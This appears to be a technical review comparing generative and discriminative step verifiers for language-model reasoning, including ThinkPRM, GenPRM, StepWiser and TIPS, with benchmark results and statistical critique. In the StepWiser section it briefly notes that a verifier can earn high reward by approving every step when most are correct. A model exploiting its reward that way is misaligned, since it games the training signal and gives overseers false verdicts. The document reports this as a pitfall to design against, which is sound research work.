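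Two papers report very different scores for ThinkPRM, probably because one scores its verdict on the whole solution and the other scores its verdicts on individual steps. Khalifa and colleagues report F1 scores of 87.3% and 85.7% for the 14-billion-parameter version on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.9% and 52.9% for the same version on the same parts, using the benchmark's official measure, which requires the verifier to identify the first wrong step. Khalifa and colleagues asked their prompted judges only for a yes or no on the whole solution, and most likely scored ThinkPRM the same way. If so, ThinkPRM often detects that a solution is wrong without finding where.

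### More checks or longer ones

A discriminative verifier gives the same score each time it runs on a solution, but a generative verifier can use extra computing time in two ways. In parallel scaling, the system samples several independent chains and averages their scores. In sequential scaling, it makes the model continue a finished chain and check again.

Beam search on MATH problems improved by more than 5 percentage points when the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM guided it with four parallel chains instead of one. The 14-billion-parameter version also selected better answers with four chains, but eight were hardly better than four.

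For sequential scaling, Khalifa and colleagues ended each round with a new prompt, such as "Let me double check" or "Did I miss something?". They varied the wording because a repeated phrase led the model to repeat its previous check. On 200 olympiad-level solutions from ProcessBench, ThinkPRM improved as its chains grew longer, while a prompted judge with the same base model got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. At equal length, ThinkPRM scored 7.2 points higher than the judge. When the team gave parallel and sequential scaling the same number of tokens, the results were close, though parallel chains did slightly better in some cases.

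Averaging helps only if the chains make different mistakes and are right more often than not. With three independent chains, the majority is right 78% of the time if each chain has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, but only 35% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Because the chains all come from one model, extra checks will mostly repeat any factual error it has memorized, such as the misquoted statute in the earlier legal example.

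### Checks that run code

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added evidence from outside the model. For each step, their verifier writes an analysis in prose and then a short Python program that tests the step. The system runs the program and adds its output to the text, and the verifier then gives its verdict. The step's score is the probability that the verifier assigns to "Yes" as the verdict. With several samples, the system averages the scores.

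GenPRM's labels come from Monte Carlo estimation rather than human annotators. Another model completes the solution many times from the end of each step, and the share of completions that reach the reference answer shows how promising that point is. A common convention counts a step as correct if any completion succeeds, but this can accept wrong steps because a capable solver often recovers from an error. Zhao and colleagues instead divide the share after the step by the share before it, and accept the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. A fall from 60% to 54% gives a ratio of 0.9, so the step passes. A further fall to 27% gives 0.5, so that step counts as wrong even though more than a quarter of the completions still succeed. Using this ratio raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 73.2% to 75.2%.

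QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model, then wrote the analyses and programs for training. Zhao and colleagues kept a solution only if QwQ's verdicts matched the estimated labels at every step, a procedure they call consensus filtering. They discarded about 51% of the data and kept 23,000 examples, all from MATH problems.

One experiment compared several trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter verifier to find out which part of the check mattered. The scores are average F1 on ProcessBench, using eight sampled checks for any version that writes something before its verdict.

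| Trained to write | Used when checking | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| verdict only | verdict only | 60.0 |
| code | code, with output | 69.6 |
| analysis | analysis | 78.8 |
| analysis and code | code, with output | 66.5 |
| analysis and code | analysis | 79.3 |
| analysis and code | analysis and code, without output | 79.9 |
| analysis and code | analysis and code, with output | 80.5 |

Writing an analysis adds almost 19 points to the verdict-only version, and running code as well adds only 1.2 more. Even with a single check per step, the full verifier reaches 75.2%. Comparing the versions with and without written analysis is close to the comparison needed to follow up the discriminative results, because both share a base model, training solutions and labels. However, the version that writes an analysis was also trained on text from the much larger QwQ, which may account for some of its lead.

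The prose analysis could carry over to history or law, and it accounts for nearly all of the benefit in mathematics. Code would also help with calculations in other subjects, such as counting the days to a legal deadline, but a program cannot correct the limitation period if the verifier supplies the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM only on mathematics and left general reasoning to future work.

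In the conference version of *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when few tokens were available, sampling more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than using tokens on checks.

### Rewarding the verdict

ThinkPRM and GenPRM learn by imitating checks that a larger model wrote. With reinforcement learning, the verifier instead writes its own checks during training and becomes more likely to write the kinds that lead to correct verdicts.

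In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this method at Meta. They first taught the solver to divide its solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, because splitting solutions at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that explains it. They then labelled each chunk by Monte Carlo estimation, with 16 completions from each point. The verifier reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

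The training algorithm, GRPO, samples four checks of the same chunk and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It then makes the checks that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. If all four reach the same verdict, the model learns nothing from them. Because of this, early runs with the larger model stalled after about 200 training steps. Xiong and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to keep the checks varied. They also balanced correct and incorrect chunks in the data, because a verifier can earn a good reward by approving everything when most chunks are correct. Without balancing, average F1 fell from 60.5% to 47.9%, although only 56.5% of the unbalanced labels were positive.

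Xiong and colleagues' comparisons separate the effect of writing an analysis from the effect of reinforcement learning. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, a conventionally trained discriminative verifier scored 35.7% on ProcessBench. A verifier trained by reinforcement learning to give only a verdict scored 47.9%, and one that also wrote an analysis scored 60.5%. The last verifier was not trained on analyses from a larger model, so copying a larger model cannot explain the gain from writing. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, writing an analysis added only 1.9 points, from 34.3% to 36.2%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that written checks use reasoning ability the base model already has, and that the smaller model has less of it. This agrees with the view that verifiers depend heavily on their base models.

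A generative verifier can be good without reinforcement learning. GenPRM, trained by imitation, reached 75.2%, while StepWiser, with a base model of the same size, reached at best 61.9% with a single check. However, GenPRM started from a different base model, which had already learned to reason at length. When Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate a fixed set of filtered checks, it scored only 23.1%.

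Sampling eight checks and taking the majority verdict raised StepWiser's best score by 2.2 points, while eight checks raised GenPRM's by 5.3. Xiong and colleagues attribute StepWiser's modest gain to its verdicts having only two possible values, but that cannot be the whole reason, because GenPRM's verdicts also have two. Reinforcement learning may have made StepWiser's checks too similar for a vote to correct them, which would fit the lack of variety that stalled the early runs.

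The written analysis and the reward for a right verdict could both carry over to subjects without executable checks. The labels are harder to carry over because they require questions with known answers and work badly when a solver can guess. Under the simplest of StepWiser's labelling rules, a step is correct if at least one of the 16 completions reaches the right answer. On a question with ten options, 16 blind guesses include the right one 81% of the time, so a step that ruins a legal argument would usually still be labelled correct. Guessing has less effect on rules that compare success before and after a step, as GenPRM's does.

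### Learning to check steps from final answers

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, trains a verifier without step labels. The verifier writes a chain, then a label for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. Only the verdict earns a reward. The idea is that a verifier judges the outcome better when it examines the steps properly, so rewarding the verdict should also improve the step labels it writes.

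They support this with an inequality from information theory:

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*ₑ) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

*Z* is the written chain, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true outcome, and *R* the model's internal state before it writes. The left side measures how much the chain reveals about the step labels beyond what *R* already contains. *H*(*D* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before writing, and *H*_b(*P*ₑ) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate, *P*ₑ. *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known.

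For example, suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before the verifier writes the chain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An error rate of 10% subtracts 0.47 bits. If 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain once the step labels are known, the chain must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about them. If 0.6 bits remain, the right side is negative, so the inequality gives no useful lower bound.

Fan and colleagues argue that this remaining uncertainty is small in mathematics, where the validity of the steps almost completely determines whether the answer is correct. That is doubtful for hard problems, because Zheng and colleagues' experts often found wrong steps in olympiad-level solutions with correct answers. TIPS evidently works on those problems despite the weak guarantee. With only 3,200 labelled solutions, it raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model from 59.5% to 83.5% on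 one olympiad-level part of ProcessBench and from 59.4% to 80.0% on the other. Its average over all four parts was 85.2%, compared with 79.4% for a prompted GPT-5.4.

The gains were smaller on tasks in which a model searches for information or uses software tools. In these tasks, a wrong step does not always lead to failure. The same Qwen3 model located the first error in 49.1% of cases after training, up from 43.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on average but got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

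TIPS needs only an answer key for a new subject, which is less than the other recipes need. It would be a natural method to try in law or medicine, but multiple-choice questions there can often be answered correctly for the wrong reasons, and the inequality's guarantee is weakest in that case. Fan and colleagues' results are also in tension with those of Xiong and colleagues, who concluded that verifiers learn far more from explicit step labels than from outcomes. The two teams used base models of different generations, so comparing their scores cannot show which kind of label is better.

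### Extreme scores and spreading verdicts

Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 or 1. They attribute this to the use of "yes" and "no" probabilities, which tend to be either very high or very low. The written chain probably makes this worse. Once it contains the judgement that step 3 is incorrect, "no" is the obvious continuation, whether or not the objection was sound. A score of 0.99 may therefore show only that the verdict follows from the chain. The clustering also makes best-of-*N* selection harder, because several solutions can have nearly identical scores close to 1.

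Disagreement between chains is more informative. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Carol, who spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. A solver divided 90 by 7.5, the total in hours, and concluded that editing took 12% of her time instead of 20%. The generative verifier's average score was 0.25. If each of its 32 chains scored close to 0 or 1, about eight of them missed that the solver had mixed minutes and hours. A single chain could easily have been one of those eight, and its score alone would not have revealed the mistake. Averaging does not help, however, when every chain makes the same error.

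Khalifa and colleagues call the other fault step label interference. After ThinkPRM judges one step wrong, it becomes more likely to reject later steps. The researchers observed this but did not measure how often it happens. The interference arises because a language model bases each token on all the earlier text, including its own verdicts. GenPRM is open to the same problem because it reads its analyses of earlier steps before judging the next one. StepWiser's verifier sees the solver's earlier chunks but not its own verdicts on them, which should at least prevent one written verdict from influencing the next.

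Some of this spreading is justified. Fan and colleagues show a solution that misapplies a rule about powers and then states the resulting answer. The model they prompted rightly rejected both lines. But a legal opinion may argue that a contract is void for fraud and, separately, that the claim came too late. If the verifier wrongly rejects a step about fraud, interference could lead it to also reject the argument about time, which does not depend on the fraud.

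## Verifiers trained on mathematics and tested on physics, code and other subjects

The first sign that generative training generalizes better to unfamiliar data came from preference reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. These models judge which of two answers to the same request people would prefer. Like step verifiers, they can be discriminative or generative, and two teams built both kinds from the same base model and data.

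### Preference models on new kinds of request

A discriminative preference model gives each answer a score *r*. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

*P*(A over B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is 73%. A generative preference model reads both answers together and writes "A" or "B", sometimes after some written reasoning.

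In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several such models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their first training set, UltraFeedback, contains 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests. On new pairs from the same collection, the discriminative models and the best generative ones all reached 73 to 74% accuracy. On RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, a generative model that wrote only the letter of its preferred answer outperformed the discriminative models, with 78.9%. A generative model that reasoned first reached 81.9%, and the untrained base model, prompted to reason, reached 77.8%. The models that reasoned took a majority vote over 32 samples. Voting added as much as 3.8 points on RewardBench, so a single written judgement may have been no better than the letter alone.

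The differences grew when the team trained on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, code and logic problems. The discriminative models scored about 94% on new pairs from that collection, but on RewardBench's reasoning questions the Bradley–Terry model did worse than random guessing. The letter-only model scored 70.8% on those questions, the untrained judge 76.6%, and the model trained to reason 87.2%. This last model's gain over the untrained judge did not extend to chat and safety, where it scored 75.0%, slightly below the judge's 78.0%.

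Written reasoning did not always help, either. One version learned from explanations that a model had written after seeing the right verdict. It matched the best version on data like its training data but fell below the untrained base model on RewardBench, with every training set the team used. Mahan and colleagues suspect that these explanations were too unlike what the base model would have written. The best version learned from its own reasoning, by comparing samples that reached the right verdict with samples that did not. Verifiers such as ThinkPRM, which imitate another model's checks, may therefore also transfer poorly.

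*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 400,000 training pairs and two sizes of Llama model. Its other unfamiliar test, HHH-Alignment, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Base model | Type | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | discriminative | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
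| Llama 8B | generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3B | discriminative | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3B | generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The discriminative models did better on familiar data and the generative ones on unfamiliar data. RewardBench has about 3,000 comparisons, so a six-point gap would rarely arise by chance.

These generative models write a single letter and no reasoning, so written reasoning can't explain their advantage. Wang and colleagues think that a capable language model overfits easily when trained only to turn an answer into a score. In support of this, adding an ordinary text-writing objective to the discriminative 8B model's training raised its RewardBench score to 77.4%, which closed more than half the gap, but the same addition lowered the 3B model's score. The generative models also see both answers side by side, while the discriminative ones score each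 answer alone. This could explain part of the gap, but it doesn't apply when a verifier checks a single solution.

Ranking chat answers is a different task from checking steps. In one of Mahan and colleagues' examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. Both are correct, and the first is better only because the user asked for two. A preference model can also rank two answers correctly when both contain errors, as long as it picks the one people liked more. A step verifier has no second answer to compare and has to determine whether a particular claim is true or follows from earlier ones. The preference results therefore support the idea that training a model to output scores can make it brittle, but they are weak evidence about whether a written check would catch an error in physics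 or law.

### ThinkPRM's physics and code tests

Khalifa and colleagues trained the step verifier ThinkPRM only on mathematics, then used it to select among other models' answers in physics and code. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct answered the 86 physics questions in GPQA-Diamond, and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs for 200 LiveCodeBench problems.

The main comparison was between ThinkPRM and a discriminative verifier built from the same 14-billion-parameter base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Like Zeng and colleagues' verifiers, the discriminative verifier predicts a plus or minus sign after each step. Its training data included 712,000 step labels from PRM800K, almost ninety times as many as ThinkPRM's.

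ThinkPRM led the discriminative verifier by 8 percentage points in physics and 4.5 in code. Khalifa and colleagues repeat both figures in the abstract of the 2026 journal version. The physics figure comes from the largest sample, 32 solutions per question, where the discriminative verifier's accuracy dropped sharply. ThinkPRM's lead was presumably smaller with fewer solutions. A weighted vote should normally improve with more solutions, so either the discriminative verifier gave high scores to wrong solutions or the sample was unlucky.

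Khalifa and colleagues use weighted majority voting for the code test but do not explain when two programs count as the same answer. If every program counts as a separate answer, the vote just picks the program with the highest score, which is a harder test of the verifier.

They also tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong discriminative verifier from another team, on the code problems. It did poorly, and they conclude that discriminative verifiers are fragile when the subject changes. But Chen and colleagues' mathematics-trained discriminative verifier did help on LiveCodeBench. Its base was a general model with 72 billion parameters, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was built on a small model specialised in mathematics. A discriminative verifier can evidently help with code if its base model is large and general enough, so the poor result from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is not good evidence against discriminative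 verifiers in general.

Khalifa and colleagues divided the physics questions into four levels of difficulty, based on how often the solver answered each one correctly in 32 attempts. ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly in the three harder levels, and they found a similar pattern in mathematics. They suggest that written reasoning helps the verifier with harder problems.

This is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear with any two verifiers of unequal quality. If the solver is right in 30 of 32 attempts, almost any verifier will select the right answer, so the two can differ only on questions where the solver often fails. The groups are also small. Four equal groups would have 21 or 22 questions each, and one question would change a group's accuracy by almost 5 points.

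### How easily chance could produce these leads

A lead of 8 points on 86 questions amounts to about seven questions, and 4.5 points on 200 problems is nine problems. The standard error describes how much such a difference typically varies from one random set of questions to another. If two systems each answer a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

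√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.5/86) = 0.076, or 7.6 points, for physics and √(0.5/200) = 0.05, or 5 points, for code. The solver's accuracy on LiveCodeBench is likely to be well below 50%, and at 20% the standard error for code would be 4 points.

| Test | Lead | In questions | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond physics | 8 points | 7 of 86 | 7.6 points | −7 to +23 |
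| LiveCodeBench | 4.5 points | 9 of 200 | 5.0 points | −5 to +14 |

Each lead is about one standard error. Combined, they come to about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. By this calculation, the results favour ThinkPRM but don't establish that it is better.

The calculation is too pessimistic, however, because it treats the verifiers as if they had been tested on different questions, when both were tested on the same ones. On many of these questions, both verifiers probably selected the right answer or both a wrong one, which doesn't show which verifier is better. A paired test uses only the questions where exactly one verifier succeeded. If the two were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that succeeded on any such question.

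The same lead of seven questions can then be strong or weak evidence that one verifier is better. The cases below are invented, and the last column gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the verifiers were equally good.

| Only ThinkPRM right | Only discriminative verifier right | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 13 | 0.30 |

In the first case, the evidence for ThinkPRM would be fairly strong. In the last, the two verifiers would disagree often, and ThinkPRM's lead could easily be due to chance. Khalifa and colleagues report neither a paired test nor the counts needed to run one. They could easily settle this by publishing which questions each verifier got right. Repeating the experiment with new solutions would also help, because the discriminative verifier's accuracy might not drop in the same way with another 32 attempts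 per question.

### What the shared base model rules out

Both verifiers started from the same model, so differences in pretraining, such as exposure to physics or code, cannot explain ThinkPRM's lead. This control is the best feature of the design, and most comparisons between published verifiers lack it.

The most important of the other differences may be how much training changed each model. ThinkPRM went through 1,000 examples three times in batches of 16, for about 190 weight updates. The discriminative verifier went through 98,000 examples once in batches of 8, for about 12,000 updates. ThinkPRM was also trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Khalifa and colleagues mention no such restriction for the discriminative verifier.

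Long training on mathematics alone could make a verifier worse at physics. ThinkPRM also did somewhat worse outside mathematics when trained on 65,000 chains instead of 1,000. The discriminative verifier may therefore have done poorly because it was trained on too much mathematics rather than because it can't generate text. Khalifa and colleagues trained smaller discriminative versions, including one on 1,000 examples, but report only their ProcessBench results. An obvious next experiment would be to test the version trained on 1,000 examples on the same physics and code solutions.

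The scoring method may also have held the discriminative verifier back. Khalifa and colleagues used its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution, but Zeng and colleagues got better results on MMLU-Pro by using the lowest step score. ThinkPRM avoids this problem because it produces a separate judgment of the whole solution after checking the steps. It also uses far more computing time, since it can generate up to 8,192 tokens for each solution.

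In mathematics, Khalifa and colleagues compare ThinkPRM with its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, prompted as a judge without verification training. But they give no score for this judge when they report the physics and code results. The base model already produces long reasoning and has a good deal of physics knowledge, so verification training may account for little of ThinkPRM's lead.

Physics and code are also the subjects where mathematical training is most likely to help. Even Zeng and colleagues' mathematics-trained discriminative verifiers helped in physics, though hardly at all in law or history. Khalifa and colleagues' two tests don't show how well ThinkPRM would verify a legal or medical argument that contains no calculation.

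### Finding the wrong step in science and logic

Both tests measure answer selection. A verifier can improve this without identifying which step is wrong, for instance by giving low scores to solutions that ramble or end in an implausible number. To test whether it checks the reasoning, researchers need people to mark the errors in solutions from other subjects.

Few collections of reasoning with marked errors go beyond mathematics. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists two. BIG-Bench Mistake (2023) contains logical reasoning with the first error marked. MR-Ben (2024) covers mathematics, logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code. The full MR-Ben task requires a model to find the first error, explain it and correct it.

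Pisano and Navigli tested discriminative verifiers on six of MR-Ben's subjects. These verifiers output only numbers, so the test left out the explanations and corrections and used the same F1 measure as ProcessBench. The rows marked "with planning" show verifiers also trained on the planning puzzles described earlier.

| Verifier | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
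| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.5 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K | 47.5 | 40.0 | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| Qwen 7B, with planning | 53.6 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 27.6 |
| Llama 8B, PRM800K | 39.3 | 30.7 | 27.3 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 8B, with planning | 44.4 | 42.1 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 35.5 | 28.1 |

All five verifiers do best in mathematics, and the first four do clearly better in physics and chemistry than in biology, medicine and logic. The order is roughly the same in the answer-selection results, so voting does not explain the weakness outside quantitative subjects. The scores come from different questions, though, and the logic problems may be harder.

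A lack of subject knowledge cannot fully explain these scores. Logic has the lowest score in three of the five rows and the second lowest in the other two, even though logic puzzles need few specialised facts. The planning puzzles contain no biology or medicine, yet adding them raised the Llama verifier's F1 by 11.6 points in biology and 11.5 in medicine. Llama must already have contained enough knowledge to find many of the errors in those subjects, and training on mathematics alone had not taught the verifier to use it.

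The base model's knowledge probably still matters. With the planning data, the Llama verifier did better than the Qwen verifier in biology and medicine but worse in mathematics. The Llama base model is general-purpose, while the Qwen one is specialised in mathematics. Before the planning data was added, however, the two verifiers were almost equal in medicine.

Seemingly minor training choices also had large effects. Zheng and colleagues had trained a verifier from the same Qwen model on the same human-labelled data, PRM800K, but treated steps labelled "neutral" as correct. Pisano and Navigli kept "neutral" as a middle grade and trained their verifier to predict the grade, which raised average F1 outside mathematics from 21.4% to 27.6%. Results from a single discriminative verifier, such as the one in the ThinkPRM comparison, are therefore weak evidence about discriminative verifiers in general.

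On Rooms, one kind of puzzle in their own planning set, the mathematics-trained verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted every flawless solution but found the first error in only 9.5% of flawed ones, because it approved nearly everything. After further training on other kinds of planning puzzles, it found 83.1% of first errors and still accepted 98.9% of flawless solutions.

A verifier that approves every step may still score wrong steps lower than correct ones. Its scores may be too high throughout an unfamiliar subject, so that a wrong step gets 0.80 and the correct ones get 0.95. No step then falls below a threshold of 0.5, but the wrong solution still ranks lower in a vote. This may be one reason why verifiers with poor F1 scores can help select answers.

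Pisano and Navigli also read 100 examples from several benchmarks. They report that planning data helped verifiers notice invalid assumptions and misreadings of the problem, as well as calculation errors. In planning, an action is allowed only if certain conditions hold, and they suggest that verifiers trained to check such conditions also do so in ordinary prose. In a legal argument, this would mean checking whether a rule applies before drawing conclusions from it.

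Step verifiers transfer no better to commonsense questions than to science. Pisano and Navigli cite *ReTraceQA* (2026), a benchmark of small models' reasoning about everyday situations, as further evidence that leading step verifiers generalise poorly beyond mathematics.

### Written critics on DeltaBench

Pisano and Navigli did not test generative verifiers. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes written criticism in its comparison and introduces a benchmark called DeltaBench. The benchmark has 1,236 long solutions by early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1: 562 in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 in general reasoning. The team divided each solution into sections, 16 on average, and people with master's degrees or doctorates marked every section that contained an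 error.

The F1 score on DeltaBench differs from the one on ProcessBench. For each solution, it combines recall (the share of wrong sections that the model flags) with precision (the share of flagged sections that are wrong). The final score is the average over all solutions. A model can therefore earn partial credit without finding the first error.

The critics in this test are general language models prompted to list the sections that contain errors. Unlike generative verifiers such as ThinkPRM, they had no verification training.

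| Model | Type | Maths | Code | Sciences | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | discriminative | 29.6 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | discriminative | 24.2 | 22.0 | 31.1 | 35.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek | discriminative | 12.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | written critic | 37.6 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | written critic | 33.3 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
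| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | written critic | 21.5 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | written critic | 11.6 | 25.9 | 29.9 | 15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | written critic | 9.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 | 12.0 |

The best generative critics did better than the best discriminative verifiers in every subject, including mathematics, where Zheng and colleagues had also found that discriminative verifiers usually trailed prompted critics. GPT-4-turbo's lead in the sciences is therefore not in itself evidence of better transfer. It is probably a much larger model that would do better at most tasks.

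On DeltaBench, 16 of the 17 generative critics that He and colleagues tested scored higher in code than in mathematics, and the other scored about the same. The two Qwen verifiers, the strongest of the discriminative ones, scored lower in code. Khalifa and colleagues likewise found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does poorly on programs. In the sciences, every model, including the discriminative verifiers, scored higher than it did in mathematics, so DeltaBench gives no sign that training on mathematics made the discriminative verifiers especially weak in science.

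That seems to contradict the MR-Ben results, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's F1 was 55.5% in mathematics but below 40% in every science. The scoring rules may explain part of the difference. On DeltaBench, He and colleagues flagged any section whose score was more than one standard deviation below that verifier's average. If a verifier's scores were all too high, the threshold would rise too, and the lowest-scoring sections could still be flagged. The rule compensates for the kind of failure that Rooms exposed, but it needs scores from a whole collection of solutions. The science group is also small, so differences of a few points mean little.

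He and colleagues also checked how often the section each verifier scored lowest was actually wrong, a measure that needs no threshold. It was wrong in 49.2% of solutions for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 41.1% for the 72-billion-parameter version. The smaller verifier was at least as good at finding errors, although the larger one is better at selecting answers to science questions. This is another reason not to treat answer selection as a substitute for locating errors.

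Models that write critiques did not always do well. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ThinkPRM's base model, did worse than the discriminative verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in every subject. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is closer in size to that verifier, came within about 2 points of it in code and the sciences but was far behind in mathematics and general reasoning. These comparisons are confounded by differences in base model, training and scoring rules. DeltaBench would be a good test of both ThinkPRM and the discriminative verifier built from the same base model.

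The kinds of error also varied by subject. In mathematics, faulty reasoning made up 25.3% of errors and miscalculation 15.4%. In physics, chemistry and biology, misunderstanding was most common, at 20.4%, followed by wrong knowledge and faulty reasoning at 17.3% each. Most models were best at finding miscalculations and worst at finding a bad choice of strategy. Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek, for example, reached an F1 of 22% on miscalculations and did much worse on the four other common types. A verifier that has mainly learned to catch wrong arithmetic will miss many of the errors that matter in biology, even if it checks physics calculations well.

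## Four kinds of verifier compared across fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues built discriminative and generative versions of both step and outcome verifiers, using the same base models and the same solutions for all four. In mathematics, the two generative verifiers did best. Across the fourteen subjects of MMLU-Pro, the generative outcome verifier was clearly ahead and the other three were close together.

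### Four verifiers from one base model

The discriminative step verifier scores a solution by the lowest score among its steps, as in VersaPRM. The generative step verifier follows ThinkPRM's method. Both generative verifiers average the probability of "Yes" over several verification chains.

Lee and colleagues trained one group of verifiers on mathematics and another on all fourteen subjects. The second group used VersaPRM's training data.

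| | Mathematics | Fourteen subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B and 7B | R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, R1-Distill-Llama 8B, Qwen3-8B |
| Training solutions | PRM800K | MMLU-Pro |
| Source of step labels | people | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
| A solution counts as correct if | every step is correct | the final answer is correct |
| Chains for training the generative outcome verifier | 34,286 | 171,780 |
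| Chains for training the generative step verifier | 35,666 | 94,156 |
| Chains sampled per solution in testing | 16 | 10 |

QwQ-32B generated four training chains per solution for each kind of generative verifier. The team kept the chains whose verdicts matched the labels, and trained all four kinds of verifier with LoRA in a single pass over the data.

The training labels change along with the subjects. In mathematics, the outcome verifiers learned from careful human step labels, condensed into one label per solution. In the fourteen subjects, they learned from an answer key, while the step verifiers learned from a language model's labels, about a quarter of which are wrong by Zeng and colleagues' estimate. If step verifiers look worse outside mathematics, their labels may be as much the cause as the subjects.

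The generative verifiers also had the advantage of learning from text written by a much larger model, QwQ. In one training example, a shopper sees that a display case is about to fall on a stranger and does nothing. The solution concludes that she had no duty to act. QwQ's check covers Good Samaritan laws, which protect people who help but don't oblige anyone to do so. It also covers whether some jurisdictions impose a duty when helping is safe, and the traditional common law position that there is no such duty, before ending with "Yes". A generative verifier trained to reproduce this check is also taught some tort law, while a discriminative verifier receives only the label "correct" for the same solution.

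QwQ's checks sometimes contain mistakes. In another example, a neighbour testifies that she has frequently observed a pedestrian and that he "always" crosses outside the crosswalk. The solver treats this as admissible evidence of a habit. QwQ's chain includes the objection that "frequently" may not be regular enough to count as a habit, but that word describes how often the neighbour saw him, not how often he crossed there. The chain still entered the training data because both it and the labels marked all four steps correct.

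### In mathematics, writing helps

Lee and colleagues first checked whether their verifiers reproduced earlier findings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each grade-school and MATH problem, and the verifiers chose among them by best-of-*N*. The discriminative step verifier did better than the discriminative outcome verifier, as Lightman and colleagues had found. With the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the discriminative outcome verifier did worse than majority voting. Both generative verifiers outperformed both discriminative ones, and the generative outcome verifier did slightly better than the generative step verifier.

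The results on ProcessBench were similar, though this advantage depended partly on repeated sampling. Averaging more chains improved the generative verifiers. With only a few chains, the generative step verifier sometimes did worse than the discriminative verifiers, for example on one of the olympiad-level parts.

### Results across the fourteen subjects

For the main test, five solvers answered the 2,063 MMLU-Pro test questions, and each verifier picked one of 16 solutions per question. All the verifiers in this table started from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

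| Solver | Majority voting | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative step | Generative outcome | Generative step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.35 | 61.13 | 60.32 | 65.29 | 59.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.51 | 67.96 | 68.02 | 70.06 | 67.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.54 | 64.93 | 64.88 | 69.96 | 64.34 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.01 | 61.93 | 61.27 | 64.59 | 62.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.04 | 72.18 | 72.63 | 76.02 | 73.79 |

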